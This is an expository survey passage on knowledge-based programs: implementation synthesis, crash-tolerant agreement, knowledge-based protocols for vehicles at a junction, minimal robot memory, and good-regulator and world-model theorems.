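An ordinary program generates exactly one system in a given setting. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, show that a knowledge-based program may generate none, one or many, and give a sufficient condition for exactly one that covers many programs in the literature. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, use a version of this condition that requires the knowledge tests to contain no temporal operators, such as "eventually", and the agents to always know the time.

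Under these conditions, an agent's knowledge at time 5 depends only on which situations are possible at time 5, and these depend only on what the agents did before then. A designer can therefore construct the runs one step at a time, without guessing. The initial situations determine what the agents know at time 0, which determines their actions, which determine the situations at time 1, and so on.

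Giving the robot a clock rules out the second implementation. By time 4 the robot cannot have passed cell 4, so any reading of 3 or more means it is in the region and must halt. A robot at cell 4 always gets such a reading, so no robot reaches cell 5 at time 5. The same argument applies at every later step, so "halt at 3 or more" is the only implementation. Without a clock, the robot cannot distinguish a reading of 4 at time 4 from a reading of 4 at time 9, so its behaviour at the later time affects what it knows at the earlier one.

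A clock alone doesn't guarantee that a program has only one implementation. The program that sets a bit if the bit will eventually be 1 has two even when the agent has a clock, because its test refers to what the agent will do later. Avoiding temporal operators doesn't guarantee it either, since the test "I am in the region" contains none and the robot's program has two implementations when the robot has no clock.

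### Finding implementations by machine

An obvious method is to try every set of readings at which the robot could halt. If its sensor has 11 possible readings, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, such sets, and each is easy to check in the way described above. But the number of sets doubles with every additional reading. For agents that see only their current observation, deciding whether any implementation exists is NP-complete if the knowledge tests contain no temporal operators, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Huang and van der Meyden (2016) prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a particular fixed program with one agent, so the difficulty can come entirely from the environment.

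These results assume that the input lists every state of the environment separately. In practice, engineers describe an environment by its variables, so a short description can represent a very large number of states. An agent that observes 20 on-off variables has about a million observations, and so 2 to the power of about a million possible rules for a single action. With such descriptions the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the length of the description.

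With early tools, people had to find an implementation themselves. They proposed one, and a program called an epistemic model checker tested whether the agents' actions matched their knowledge. If the two didn't match, the checker could supply a counterexample to guide the next attempt. MCK, one of these checkers, can confirm that "halt at 3 or more" is correct for the robot.

In 2013, Huang and van der Meyden extended MCK to find implementations itself, and described the result as the first practical tool for doing so. It handles cases with exactly one implementation, so it can work forwards in time without trying alternatives. Agents either know the time and their current observation, or remember all their observations. The tool stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent yes-or-no functions compactly by merging identical parts. In the muddy children puzzle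 with 20 children, there are about a million combinations of clean and muddy foreheads, and a diagram can often represent a set of these combinations without listing each one.

Huang and van der Meyden tested the tool on the muddy children puzzle and on a protocol for electing a leader among computers in a ring. For the puzzle, they compared its performance with that of DEMO, a model checker that lists states explicitly and solves a closely related problem. The new tool accepts only programs that terminate, because an agent that remembers everything may need an unlimited number of states if its program runs forever.

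Another version of the tool handles agents that see only their current observation, like the robot without a clock. In Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Synthesis for Epistemic Specifications with Observational Semantics*, the designer writes an ordinary program with gaps, and formulas that specify what an agent must know at each gap. The tool then finds every way of filling the gaps. Their example is mutual exclusion, in which several computers share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. A waiting computer may start printing when it knows that no other computer will be printing after the next step.

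This rule is safe however the computers share information. Suppose two of them were printing at once, and consider the first moment this happened. At least one of them started on the preceding step, so it knew that no other computer would be printing after that step. What a computer knows is true, so the other one cannot have been printing. The designer decides which information the computers share, and the tool computes what each can infer from it. Huang and van der Meyden obtained several protocols from one specification.

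They later acknowledged that this method works only on small examples, because it needs exponentially many extra variables. In their 2016 paper they adopted a weaker requirement proposed by Kai Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, under which an agent may act only if it knows the condition holds, but need not act every time it does. An implementation always exists, because an agent that never acts meets this requirement. The task is to find an implementation in which the agent acts as often as possible.

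To do this, they work out what the agent would know in a larger system that contains all the runs of the final one. For a broad class of conditions, anything the agent knows in the larger system it also knows in the final one. They settle the tests in a chosen order, using each answer to narrow down the runs before the next test. For example, if Alice's test comes first, she cannot be sure there will be wine, so she brings some. They then use this result to settle Bob's test, and he brings cheese. Huang and van der Meyden identified two ways of constructing the larger system that stay as close as possible to the program's original meaning while keeping the computation polynomial.

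However, the shortcut can produce a worse rule. For the halting robot, the simplest larger system contains every run that is possible when the robot may or may not halt at any moment. A reading of 4 can then occur at cell 5, so the method produces the rule "halt at exactly 3", which is safe but can miss the region.

Gammie proved the synthesis algorithm itself correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The work dates from 2011, and the current version from March 2025. For agents that always know the time, the algorithm turns knowledge-based programs into finite automata. Isabelle can convert the algorithm into executable code, which Gammie used to produce implementations for the halting robot and the muddy children. Anyone who accepts the description of the environment and trusts Isabelle doesn't have to check each implementation separately.

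Van der Meyden and Vardi's algorithm for a single agent with perfect memory can also construct implementations of knowledge-based programs. It also accepts requirements about the future, and can choose actions for the knowledge they give the agent. Suppose that the switch with the faulty light and the unreliable timer starts on, and that the agent must always know whether the switch is on. If the agent does nothing, the timer may turn the switch off without the agent noticing. If the agent flips the switch at every step, the switch alternates between on and off, and the agent can work out its position by counting steps.

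In *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2011), Bickford, Constable and colleagues extracted a knowledge-based program from a proof. Their example was a sender that transmits a sequence of bits. They used Nuprl, a system in which a proof that something exists must show how to construct it, so a proof that some program meets a specification yields such a program. No algorithm can find all such proofs, so a person has to guide the system. Earlier methods by Halpern and Lenore Zuck then convert the extracted program into an ordinary protocol.

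### Comparison with the circuits of the 1980s

Ruler and Gapps, the compilers for situated automata, avoided the circularity. A Gapps program also tests what the robot knows, but the designer fixes what each stored value means before the compiler chooses any actions. Ruler's stored values had to be true but could be weaker than necessary, and Huang and van der Meyden's 2016 requirement is the same compromise.

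This does not make a tracking circuit any worse for the halting robot. The robot moves and produces readings under the same rules as the object on ten cells, which Rosenschein's method could track with a stored interval. Suppose the robot stores such an interval, starting with [0, 0], and halts when the interval and the current reading together place it within cells 2 to 4. The first time the sensor reads 3 or more, the robot must be at cell 2 or higher. The previous reading was at most 2, so the robot was then at cell 3 or lower and is now at cell 4 or lower. It therefore halts at once, as it would under the better of the two rules.

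This reasoning uses the previous reading and does not depend on when the robot halts, so the designer can build the perception component first. The robot without memory can manage with only the current reading because it halts at every reading of 3 or more. If it is still moving, all its earlier readings were below 3.

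## Vehicles that settle right of way by exchanging messages

A robot that halts on its own only needs to know where it is, but vehicles that meet at a junction without traffic lights also need to know about each other, because whether one can safely go depends on which others are going. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) derives driving rules for such vehicles from a knowledge-based program. Its method grew out of earlier work on computers that must agree on a value even though some may crash.

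### Agreeing on a value when machines crash

In the problem of simultaneous Byzantine agreement, n machines exchange messages in numbered rounds. Each starts with a value, 0 or 1, and at most t of them crash. A machine that crashes may still send some of its messages for that round, but it sends nothing afterwards. Every message that is sent arrives in the same round. The machines that are still running must all choose the same value in the same round, and if every machine started with the same value, they must choose that one. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, mentions two uses: releasing stock-market information fairly and coordinating the actuators of an airplane.

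Dwork and Moses (1986), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, worked out exactly when such a decision is possible. If one running machine chooses 0, all the running machines choose 0 in that round. So, by the argument used for the two generals, it is common knowledge among them that they are choosing 0. They may choose 0 only if some machine started with 0, so it is also common knowledge that some machine did. Conversely, once it is common knowledge that some machine started with a particular value, the machines can safely choose that value. Unlike the generals, they can reach common knowledge, because at most t of them ever fail.

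To decide as fast as possible, each machine sends all its information to all the others in every round. The machines then need a "clean" round, in which no machine detects a new crash. In that round, all the surviving machines receive messages from the same senders, so they end up with the same information about the starting values. New crashes can be detected in at most t rounds, so at least one of the first t + 1 rounds must be clean, and the machines can always decide by round t + 1.

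They can often decide earlier. Let c_r be the number of crashes that the surviving machines, taken together, have noticed by the end of round r. The earliest possible round for a decision is

t + 1 − D, where D is the largest value of c_r − r in the run, or 0 if that is never positive

For example, suppose at most five of ten machines can crash, and any machine that crashes does so before sending anything in that round.

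| Crashes | D | Round of decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| One in each of rounds 1 to 5 | 0 | 6 |
| One in round 1, three in round 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three in round 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Five in round 1 | 4 | 2 |

The machines take longest when none of them crashes. If three of the five possible crashes happen in round 1, only two more can follow, so at least one of rounds 2, 3 and 4 must be clean. If all five happen in round 1, one further round is enough for the machines to share what they know. If only one machine notices a crash and then crashes before passing on the news, its own crash counts toward the five, so the delay does not increase the longest time the machines can take.

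No protocol can do better in any run. Before round t + 1 − D, series of small changes connect the actual run to runs in which every machine started with 0 and to runs in which every machine started with 1. Each change is undetectable to some running machine, so neither starting value can be common knowledge. According to Moses, no earlier protocol had stopped before round t + 1.

*Revisiting Simultaneous Consensus with Crash Failures* (Moses and Raynal, 2008) gives a simple algorithm in which each machine sends, instead of its complete history, only the smallest starting value it has heard of and a list of the machines it did not hear from in the previous round. In round r, if these lists show x crashes before that round, the machine calculates r + t − x. It decides when the round number equals the smallest result so far. With three crashes in round 1 of the example, the calculation in round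 2 gives 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, and the machines decide in round 4.

### Protocols that cannot be improved upon

If the machines may decide at different times, no protocol is fastest in every run. One protocol can let any machine that starts with 0 choose 0 immediately, and another can do the same for 1. A protocol as fast as both would make every machine choose its own starting value before hearing from the others, so machines with different starting values would disagree. Researchers therefore look for "unbeatable" protocols, which are correct protocols that no other correct protocol can match for every machine in every run while being faster in some.

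Halpern, Moses and Orli Waarts introduced this notion and showed that any agreement protocol can be turned into an unbeatable one that is at least as fast, though their method was not computationally efficient. *Unbeatable Consensus* (Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses, 2014) presented the first practical unbeatable protocols for systems in which machines can crash. In one of them, a machine chooses 0 as soon as it knows that some machine started with 0, and chooses 1 as soon as it knows that no machine will ever choose 0. *Good, Better, Best!* (2013) showed that a simpler protocol, which Halpern, Moses and Waarts had claimed was unbeatable, can be beaten.

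This rule fails if a faulty machine can leave out some messages and send others later. Suppose machine 1 starts with 0 and sends nothing at first, while machines 2 and 3 start with 1. Machine 2 must eventually choose 1, because machine 1 might also have started with 1. If machine 1 sends its 0 only to machine 3 just before machine 2 chooses, machine 3 chooses 0 while machine 2 chooses 1.

*Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2023) solves this by having machines ignore late reports of a 0. A machine that starts with 0 chooses 0 in round 1 and announces its choice. Any other machine chooses 0 only if it knows that another machine has just done so, and chooses 1 once it knows that no machine is choosing 0 in the current round. A 0 can therefore spread only along an unbroken chain, one machine per round. The chain can stay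 hidden from a working machine only while every machine on it is faulty, so a machine that has heard of no 0 after t + 1 rounds can choose 1.

These machines need to announce only their decisions, and no other decision rule that uses the same messages can improve on this one. Sending more information can still allow much earlier decisions. In an example with 20 machines, up to ten of which may be faulty, all start with 1 and ten faulty ones never send anything. Machines that announce only their decisions choose 1 in round 12. If they instead send everything they know, each working machine can identify the ten faulty ones after round 1. After round 2, the working machines have common knowledge of which ones are faulty, so they can decide in round 3. Alpturer and colleagues added a test for this kind of common knowledge to their program and found an efficient way to carry it out, solving a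 problem that had been open for over 20 years.

### The junction

At the junction, vehicles queue in incoming lanes, and each must leave by a particular outgoing lane. A "move" is a pair of an incoming and an outgoing lane. A list specifies which moves are compatible, meaning that two vehicles can make them in the same round without colliding. In each round, every vehicle at the front of a queue either goes or waits. The queues then move up, new vehicles may arrive, and each vehicle senses its lane and whether it is at the front. All vehicles share a clock and can broadcast to one another by radio.

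The environment determines when vehicles arrive, where they are heading and which radios fail. In every case, vehicles that go in the same round must have compatible moves (safety), and every vehicle that reaches the front must eventually get through (liveness).

A designer can start with a policy written from a view of the whole junction. For every possible history of arrivals and radio failures, the policy lists the moves that have a green light, and these moves must not conflict. An ordinary traffic light is such a policy, and so is a rule that gives priority to ambulances. The policy becomes a knowledge-based program if each vehicle goes when it knows that it is at the front and that its move is green. This is safe because what a vehicle knows is true, and green moves never conflict. Alpturer and colleagues also prove that this method, given a suitable policy, can produce any safe protocol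 in which only front vehicles go.

But a traffic light can keep a vehicle waiting at an empty junction. Their main program therefore also lets vehicles go on red if they know it is safe:

go if Kᵢ(frontᵢ ∧ (greenᵢ ∨ Vᵢ)), otherwise wait

Vᵢ means that vehicle i has a red light, but its move is compatible with the moves of all vehicles about to go on green and all those about to go on red from lanes with higher priority than i's. Lanes are prioritized in a fixed order around the junction, and the starting lane changes over time.

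Each vehicle's decision depends on what others decide in the same round, but the order of priority keeps this from being circular. Vehicles with a green light come first, then the lane with the highest priority, and each later lane's decisions depend only on those before it. The program has exactly one implementation if the vehicles share a clock and each one knows the starting lane and whether its own move is green.

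### Three vehicles, step by step

In the simplest version there are no green lights, and the starting lane moves on by one each round. Each vehicle at the front broadcasts its lane and its intended exit. It then works through the lanes with higher priority than its own and builds up a set of moves that other vehicles might make:

1. If it heard a vehicle in that lane, it adds that vehicle's move, unless the move conflicts with one already in the set. In that case the other vehicle will wait.
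2. If it heard nothing from that lane, it adds every move from the lane that is compatible with the set, because a vehicle with a broken radio could be there.
3. It goes if its own move is compatible with everything in the final set.

In a constructed example, three vehicles approach a four-way junction with one incoming lane on each side, where vehicles drive on the right. A comes from the north, B from the east and C from the south, and all three want to go straight on. The lane from the west is empty. In round 1, the order of priority is north, east, south, west.

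A has the highest priority, so its set is empty and it goes. B's set contains A's move, which crosses B's own, so B waits. C's set contains A's move but not B's, because C can work out that B is waiting. A and C are driving in opposite directions and do not conflict, so C goes as well. In round 2, priority starts in the east, and B goes.

| Situation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
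| All broadcasts arrive | A and C go | B goes | |
| A's broadcast gets lost | A goes | B goes | C goes |
| No vehicle can transmit | A goes | B goes | C goes |

If A's broadcast gets lost, C has to allow for every move from the north, including a left turn across its path, so it waits. It then has to wait for B in round 2. The lost message delays C by two rounds but does not cause a collision. If no vehicle can transmit, the vehicles take turns as they would at a traffic light. Alpturer and colleagues prove that this is optimal, in the sense defined below, when there is no communication.

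### What the proofs establish

The main program is safe whenever the moves with a green light are compatible with one another. If two vehicles go and only one has a green light, the other knew that their moves were compatible. If neither has a green light, the vehicle with lower priority knew that the moves were compatible. Every vehicle gets through if the policy repeatedly gives each move a green light. The version without green lights also guarantees that every vehicle gets through, because a vehicle at the front of its lane can always go when that lane has the highest priority. At a four-way junction, this happens within four rounds.

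Optimality is harder to define. It is not enough that no other protocol gets every vehicle through at least as early and some vehicle earlier, because a protocol can meet this condition and still make a vehicle wait for no reason. Suppose a vehicle waits at an empty junction until two others arrive, whose moves conflict with each other but not with its own. The newcomers go in one order if they have heard of the waiting vehicle and in the opposite order if they have not. If the first vehicle had left at once and they had never heard of it, they would have to use the same order whether or not it had been there, so one of them would sometimes go later than under the original protocol.

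Alpturer and colleagues therefore compare two protocols at the first moment when they send different vehicles through. One is better if, in every run where they differ, it sends all the vehicles that the other sends at that moment, plus at least one more. The main program is optimal in this sense among safe and live protocols in which vehicles broadcast the same information. Optimality in this sense is a poor guide to average waiting times. If priority in the example had started in the east, B would have gone alone while A and C waited. Sending A and C first would have let more vehicles through in that round, but neither choice counts as better, because neither group contains the other.

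### Lost messages and older vehicles

Other vehicles cannot distinguish an older vehicle without a transmitter from one whose broadcasts always get lost, so the same protocol covers both. A designer can accommodate such vehicles with a traffic light that everyone can follow. Vehicles with radios then go on red only when they know they will not get in the way of a vehicle with a green light.

The possibility of a silent vehicle slows traffic. Suppose priority in the example starts in the west, where the lane is empty. A, B and C all have to allow for a silent vehicle there, and each of their moves conflicts with something it might do. No vehicle moves in that round, even if every radio at the junction is working. If radio failures were impossible, silence would show that the lane was empty, and A and C could go. A camera that could see the empty lane would also help, and the knowledge-based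 program could use it without being changed.

The proof for the broadcast protocol allows transmitters to fail but not receivers. A broadcast therefore reaches either every vehicle at the front or none of them, and each vehicle can work out what those with higher priority will do. At a different junction, B's route crosses one of A's possible routes but not the one A has chosen, and C's route crosses only B's. If C's receiver fails, C has to allow for every route A might take. It concludes that any vehicle on B's route must be waiting, and goes. But B has heard A's broadcast and goes too, so B and C collide. Alpturer and colleagues believe that their techniques also apply when receivers fail. The knowledge-based program may well still work in that case, but this ordinary protocol would have to change.

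### Faulty sensors and false messages

In the model, sensors always correctly detect a vehicle's lane and whether it is at the front, no vehicle breaks down in the junction, and every vehicle makes the move it has announced. If A announced a right turn but drove straight on, it could hit a vehicle turning left from the east that had entered because the announced moves were compatible. Alpturer and colleagues leave for future work the case of drivers who break the protocol to get across sooner.

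Knowledge is too strong a requirement if agents can malfunction in arbitrary ways, known as Byzantine faults. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) shows that an agent in such a system can never know that an event has happened, because the agent itself might be faulty and have recorded an event that never took place. This possibility rules out knowledge even for an agent that is working perfectly.

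Researchers therefore use a weaker notion:

Bᵢ φ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)

Agent i believes φ if φ is true at every point where the agent has the same local state and is working correctly. A correct agent's beliefs are therefore true, but a faulty agent's beliefs can be false. Even work on simple crashes needs a similar notion of belief, because a machine that is still running may not know whether it will crash later. Van der Meyden defines belief relative to being nonfaulty and shows that, for simultaneous agreement, it makes no difference whether one considers the machines that never fail or those that have not failed yet.

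A message from an agent that may be lying carries even less information. If b sends the message φ, the receiver can infer only that if b is correct, b believes φ. Logicians call this "hope" and write it H_b φ. *Communication Modalities* (2024) recommends a language with both knowledge and hope, using knowledge for the preconditions of actions and hope for the content of messages. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) cites a result by Schlögl and Schmid that if at most f agents are faulty, f + 1 chains of such messages with no agents in common are enough for the receiver to believe what they report. For example, if one vehicle is faulty, a receiver can believe that an ambulance is coming when two separate chains report it, because at least one chain contains only correct vehicles.

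Replacing "knows" with "believes" in the junction program would not be enough to deal with vehicles that ignore the rules. If a faulty vehicle might enter from any lane at any time, a correct vehicle whose route crossed another's could never believe from messages alone that its way was clear, so it would wait forever. To get traffic moving, a designer would have to give the vehicles sensors that detect whether others have stopped, or assume some limit on what a faulty vehicle can do.

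## How little a robot needs to remember

A tracking circuit stores whatever its designer chose to track. This can be wasteful, because a robot may keep a detailed map when its task requires only one bit of it. Steven LaValle's group at the University of Oulu in Finland starts from the task and works out which distinctions the robot's memory has to preserve. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) study how small a robot's "brain" can be before the task becomes impossible.

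### Two coupled systems

Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, model a robot as two systems that exchange inputs and outputs. The external system is the robot's body and its surroundings, which together form the environment. Its state x determines a sensor reading, h(x). The internal system is the part that processes information. Its state ι determines an action, π(ι). At each step both states change:

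x′ = f(x, π(ι))

ι′ = φ(ι, h(x))

They call ι an information state, because it is what the robot has kept from its past readings and actions. An information transition system consists of a set of information states and a rule, such as φ, for moving from one to the next. The same idea can describe the memory of someone who watches the robot.

The largest possible memory keeps the complete history of readings and actions, which grows at every step. A designer can shrink it by labelling the histories and storing only the label, but this works only if the robot can update the label without looking back at the history. A labelling κ is sufficient if, for all histories η₁ and η₂, every action u and every reading y,

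κ(η₁) = κ(η₂) → κ(η₁, u, y) = κ(η₂, u, y)

where (η, u, y) is the history η extended by u and y. For example, "the highest reading so far" is a sufficient label, because the old maximum and the new reading determine the new maximum. "The second-highest reading so far" is not. It is 3 after readings of 3 and 5, and also after 3 and 9, but a further reading of 7 changes it to 5 in one case and 7 in the other.

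Giving every history the same label is also sufficient, but it leaves the robot with no memory. The task determines which histories must have different labels. A minimal sufficient refinement is a sufficient labelling that keeps these histories apart and cannot be made coarser without either losing sufficiency or giving two of these histories the same label.

### Red gates and green gates

In one of Sakcak and colleagues' examples, a robot moves through a ring of regions separated by gates. Each region has one red gate and one green gate. An observer learns only the colour of each gate the robot crosses, and must be able to tell at any time whether the robot has always moved in the same direction around the ring. If it has, it entered each region by one gate and left by the other, so the colours alternate. If it crosses two gates of the same colour in a row, it has turned back.

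There are 2,047 possible histories with at most ten readings, including the empty one. In 21 of them the colours alternate, and in the other 2,026 the robot has turned back at least once. The task requires only these two labels, but they are not sufficient. "Red, green" and "red, green, red" both alternate, yet if the next gate is green, the robot has turned back in one case and not in the other. The observer must therefore also remember the last colour:

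| Observer's state | Next gate is red | Next gate is green |
|---|---|---|
| No gate crossed yet | Last gate red | Last gate green |
| Last gate red | Turned back | Last gate green |
| Last gate green | Last gate red | Turned back |
| Turned back | Turned back | Turned back |

Histories of any length merge into these four states, which fit in two bits. No two of the states can be merged, because "turned back" needs a different answer from the other three, and for any two of those three there is a colour that would show a turn in one but not the other.

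The four states do not record whether the robot is going clockwise. The colours alternate in both directions, so an observer who doesn't know where the robot started could not work out its direction even from the complete history.

Sakcak and colleagues then let the robot control its own movement. It drives forward, bounces off walls and can treat a gate of either colour as a wall. They assume that its path eventually hits every part of a region's boundary, so it will find an open gate. Their solution has three states, in which the robot treats the red gate, the green gate or neither as a wall. After crossing a red gate it treats red as a wall, so it can leave only through the green one. Since it never turns back, it needs no state to record having done so.

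This policy needs at least three states, but the task needs only two. The robot could start by treating red gates as walls, cross a green gate, then treat green gates as walls, and so on. One state is too few, because a robot that always treats the same gates as walls either risks turning back or never gets round the ring.

### When the smallest memory is unique

In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) proved that if each state and input lead to exactly one next state, a labelling of the states has exactly one minimal sufficient refinement, apart from the names of the labels. Complete histories meet this condition, since adding an action and a reading to a history gives exactly one longer history. The result also holds when there are infinitely many states.

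A sufficient labelling must distinguish two histories if some sequence of future inputs would lead them to different task labels. If it gave them the same label now, then by sufficiency it would also give them the same label after any further inputs, so it could not produce the different task labels. If no such sequence exists, the two histories can share a label without affecting the task labels.

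The smallest solution is unique only if the task fixes in advance which histories must be distinguished. If the task is only to bring about some result, there may be several smallest solutions. The two-state gate robot, for instance, could just as well start by treating green as a wall. Weinstein and colleagues found that, with sensors too, several different minimal sets of distinctions can allow an agent to reach a goal. They see these sets as different adaptations to the same demands.

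How much memory a robot needs can depend more on its task than on its surroundings. Sakcak and colleagues describe a robot in an L-shaped corridor of unknown size, whose only sensor detects when a wall blocks its movement. Suppose each leg is between 1 and 10 steps long, which gives 100 possible corridors. A robot that has to report both lengths needs at least 100 states, but one that only has to reach the far end needs two, one for moving along the first leg until it is blocked and one for moving along the second.

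### Predicting every reading

The states of these small memories still carry information about the environment, such as which gate is behind the robot. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* that if a robot must predict all its sensor readings, its internal states must mirror the environment. They call a robot "surpriseless" if any two sequences of actions that lead to the same internal state also lead to the same reading. Under a condition on which states the robot can reach, being surpriseless is equivalent to bisimulation, meaning that internal and external states can be paired so that paired states agree on the reading and every action leads from one pair to another.

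A robot's memory need not be a complete copy of its environment. If a robot steps around a ring of six cells that are alternately red and green, two internal states are enough to predict every colour. Each state corresponds to three cells, so the robot never knows which of the three it is in.

### Every good regulator

Most tasks don't require perfect prediction, but Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that successful control always requires a model. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

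In their setting, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, meaning that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the response r of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state s:

r = h(s)

To see why, suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, makes the frequencies of the outcomes more unequal and so lowers the entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so we can drop all but one of them without affecting the result.

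The usual complaint is that this result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Suppose that the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or leave it alone. If each kind of weather requires a different response to keep the room comfortable, an optimal regulator's response reveals the weather. But if the building is so well insulated that the room stays comfortable without heating or cooling, a switch stuck in the "off" position is also optimal. Its response is a constant function of the weather, so the switch counts as a model of the weather by this definition.

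In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper he had seen. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, judged the theorem correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Their measure of success, entropy, is also odd because it would be the same for a regulator that kept the room permanently freezing as for one that kept it comfortable.

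The theorem also doesn't address how the regulator gets information about the system, since the regulator's response can depend directly on the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses later versions, including one by Wentworth, in which the regulator has only imperfect knowledge of that state.

### A doorstop with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a different notion of a model, which involves beliefs that change with new information. Their agent and environment are deterministic. An observer decides which combinations of the agent's internal state ι and the environment's state x count as success, so the definition covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of successful combinations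 that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

The observer can then interpret the agent as believing, in state ι, that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(ι) = {x : (ι, x) is in R}

These beliefs change under the same constraint as the stored values in Rosenschein's induced machine. The new set must include every environment state that is still possible given the old set, the agent's action and the next reading. It may also include other states, as if the agent had forgotten something. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs ψ meet this constraint exactly when no transition leads out of R.

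An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this result applies to every good regulator, not just the simplest ones, but the beliefs that the observer attributes to the agent may be trivial.

Virgo and colleagues' simplest example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, no sensor input and no choice of action. In a constructed version, the door is either open or shut, the air is either still or draughty, and neither changes while the doorstop is in place. Success means that the door is open. There are three possible choices of R:

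| Combinations in R | Belief that the observer attributes to the doorstop |
|---|---|
| Open and still, open and draughty | The door is open |
| Open and still | The door is open and the air is still |
| Open and draughty | The door is open and there is a draught |

Whichever belief an observer attributes to the doorstop, it stays the same at every step. Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take this interpretation seriously, and they contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The two-state gate robot is between the two. An observer can interpret it as believing that the gate behind it is red when it is in one state, and green when it is in the other. Because the theorem treats all these cases alike, Virgo and colleagues do not share Conant and Ashby's view that a designer must begin by building a model.

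Interpreting an object as believing something is different from finding that its state is correlated with what it supposedly believes. Once an analyst has chosen the set of runs, the definition of K determines what the doorstop knows. If the runs include both still and draughty days, the doorstop does not know whether there is a draught, but an observer can consistently interpret it as believing that there is one or that there isn't. One of these beliefs must be false, whereas anything the doorstop knows must be true.

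An interpretation can also remain consistent after the correlation between an agent and its environment no longer holds. If someone moves the doorstop to a shut door, an observer can still interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is open, because consistency depends only on the agent and the model that the observer attributes to it. That model may differ from the agent's real environment.

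Belief and knowledge coincide if R contains exactly the combinations that occur in the system. Then ψ(ι) is the set of environment states that occur together with ι, so the agent believes a fact about the environment's present state exactly when it knows that fact.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A doorstop gets by with trivial beliefs because it has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve many different goals. The term "world model" is still ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

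- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's action depends only on the goal and the history so far, with no randomness.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

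Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to step forward on a slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.7. The robot must make ten attempts, returning to the same spot each time, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: more than r successes, or at most r. The chance of more than 6 successes is about 65 percent, and the chance of more than 7 is about 38 percent. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees the robot switch at r = 7 can estimate the probability as 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

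With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.10 for goals of 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,000 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the maximum error at 50 steps is almost seven times P, so the agent may know very little about such events. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve in the next step, its choices give no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

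The experiments used a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle longer goals. At every goal length tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the model, at least in small environments.

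Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what it knows. If the system contains only one environment, even a doorstop counts as knowing all the probabilities under the definition of K, because they are the same at every point. To get a more useful answer, an analyst could include many environments, treat the agent's whole policy as part of its local state, and keep only the runs in which the agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply. The same policy could then occur only in environments with similar probabilities, so the agent would know the probabilities to within the theorem's error bound. As with the machine that has been given the product of two primes, the agent might have no practical way to extract what it knows.

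*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that for agents that don't act at random, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

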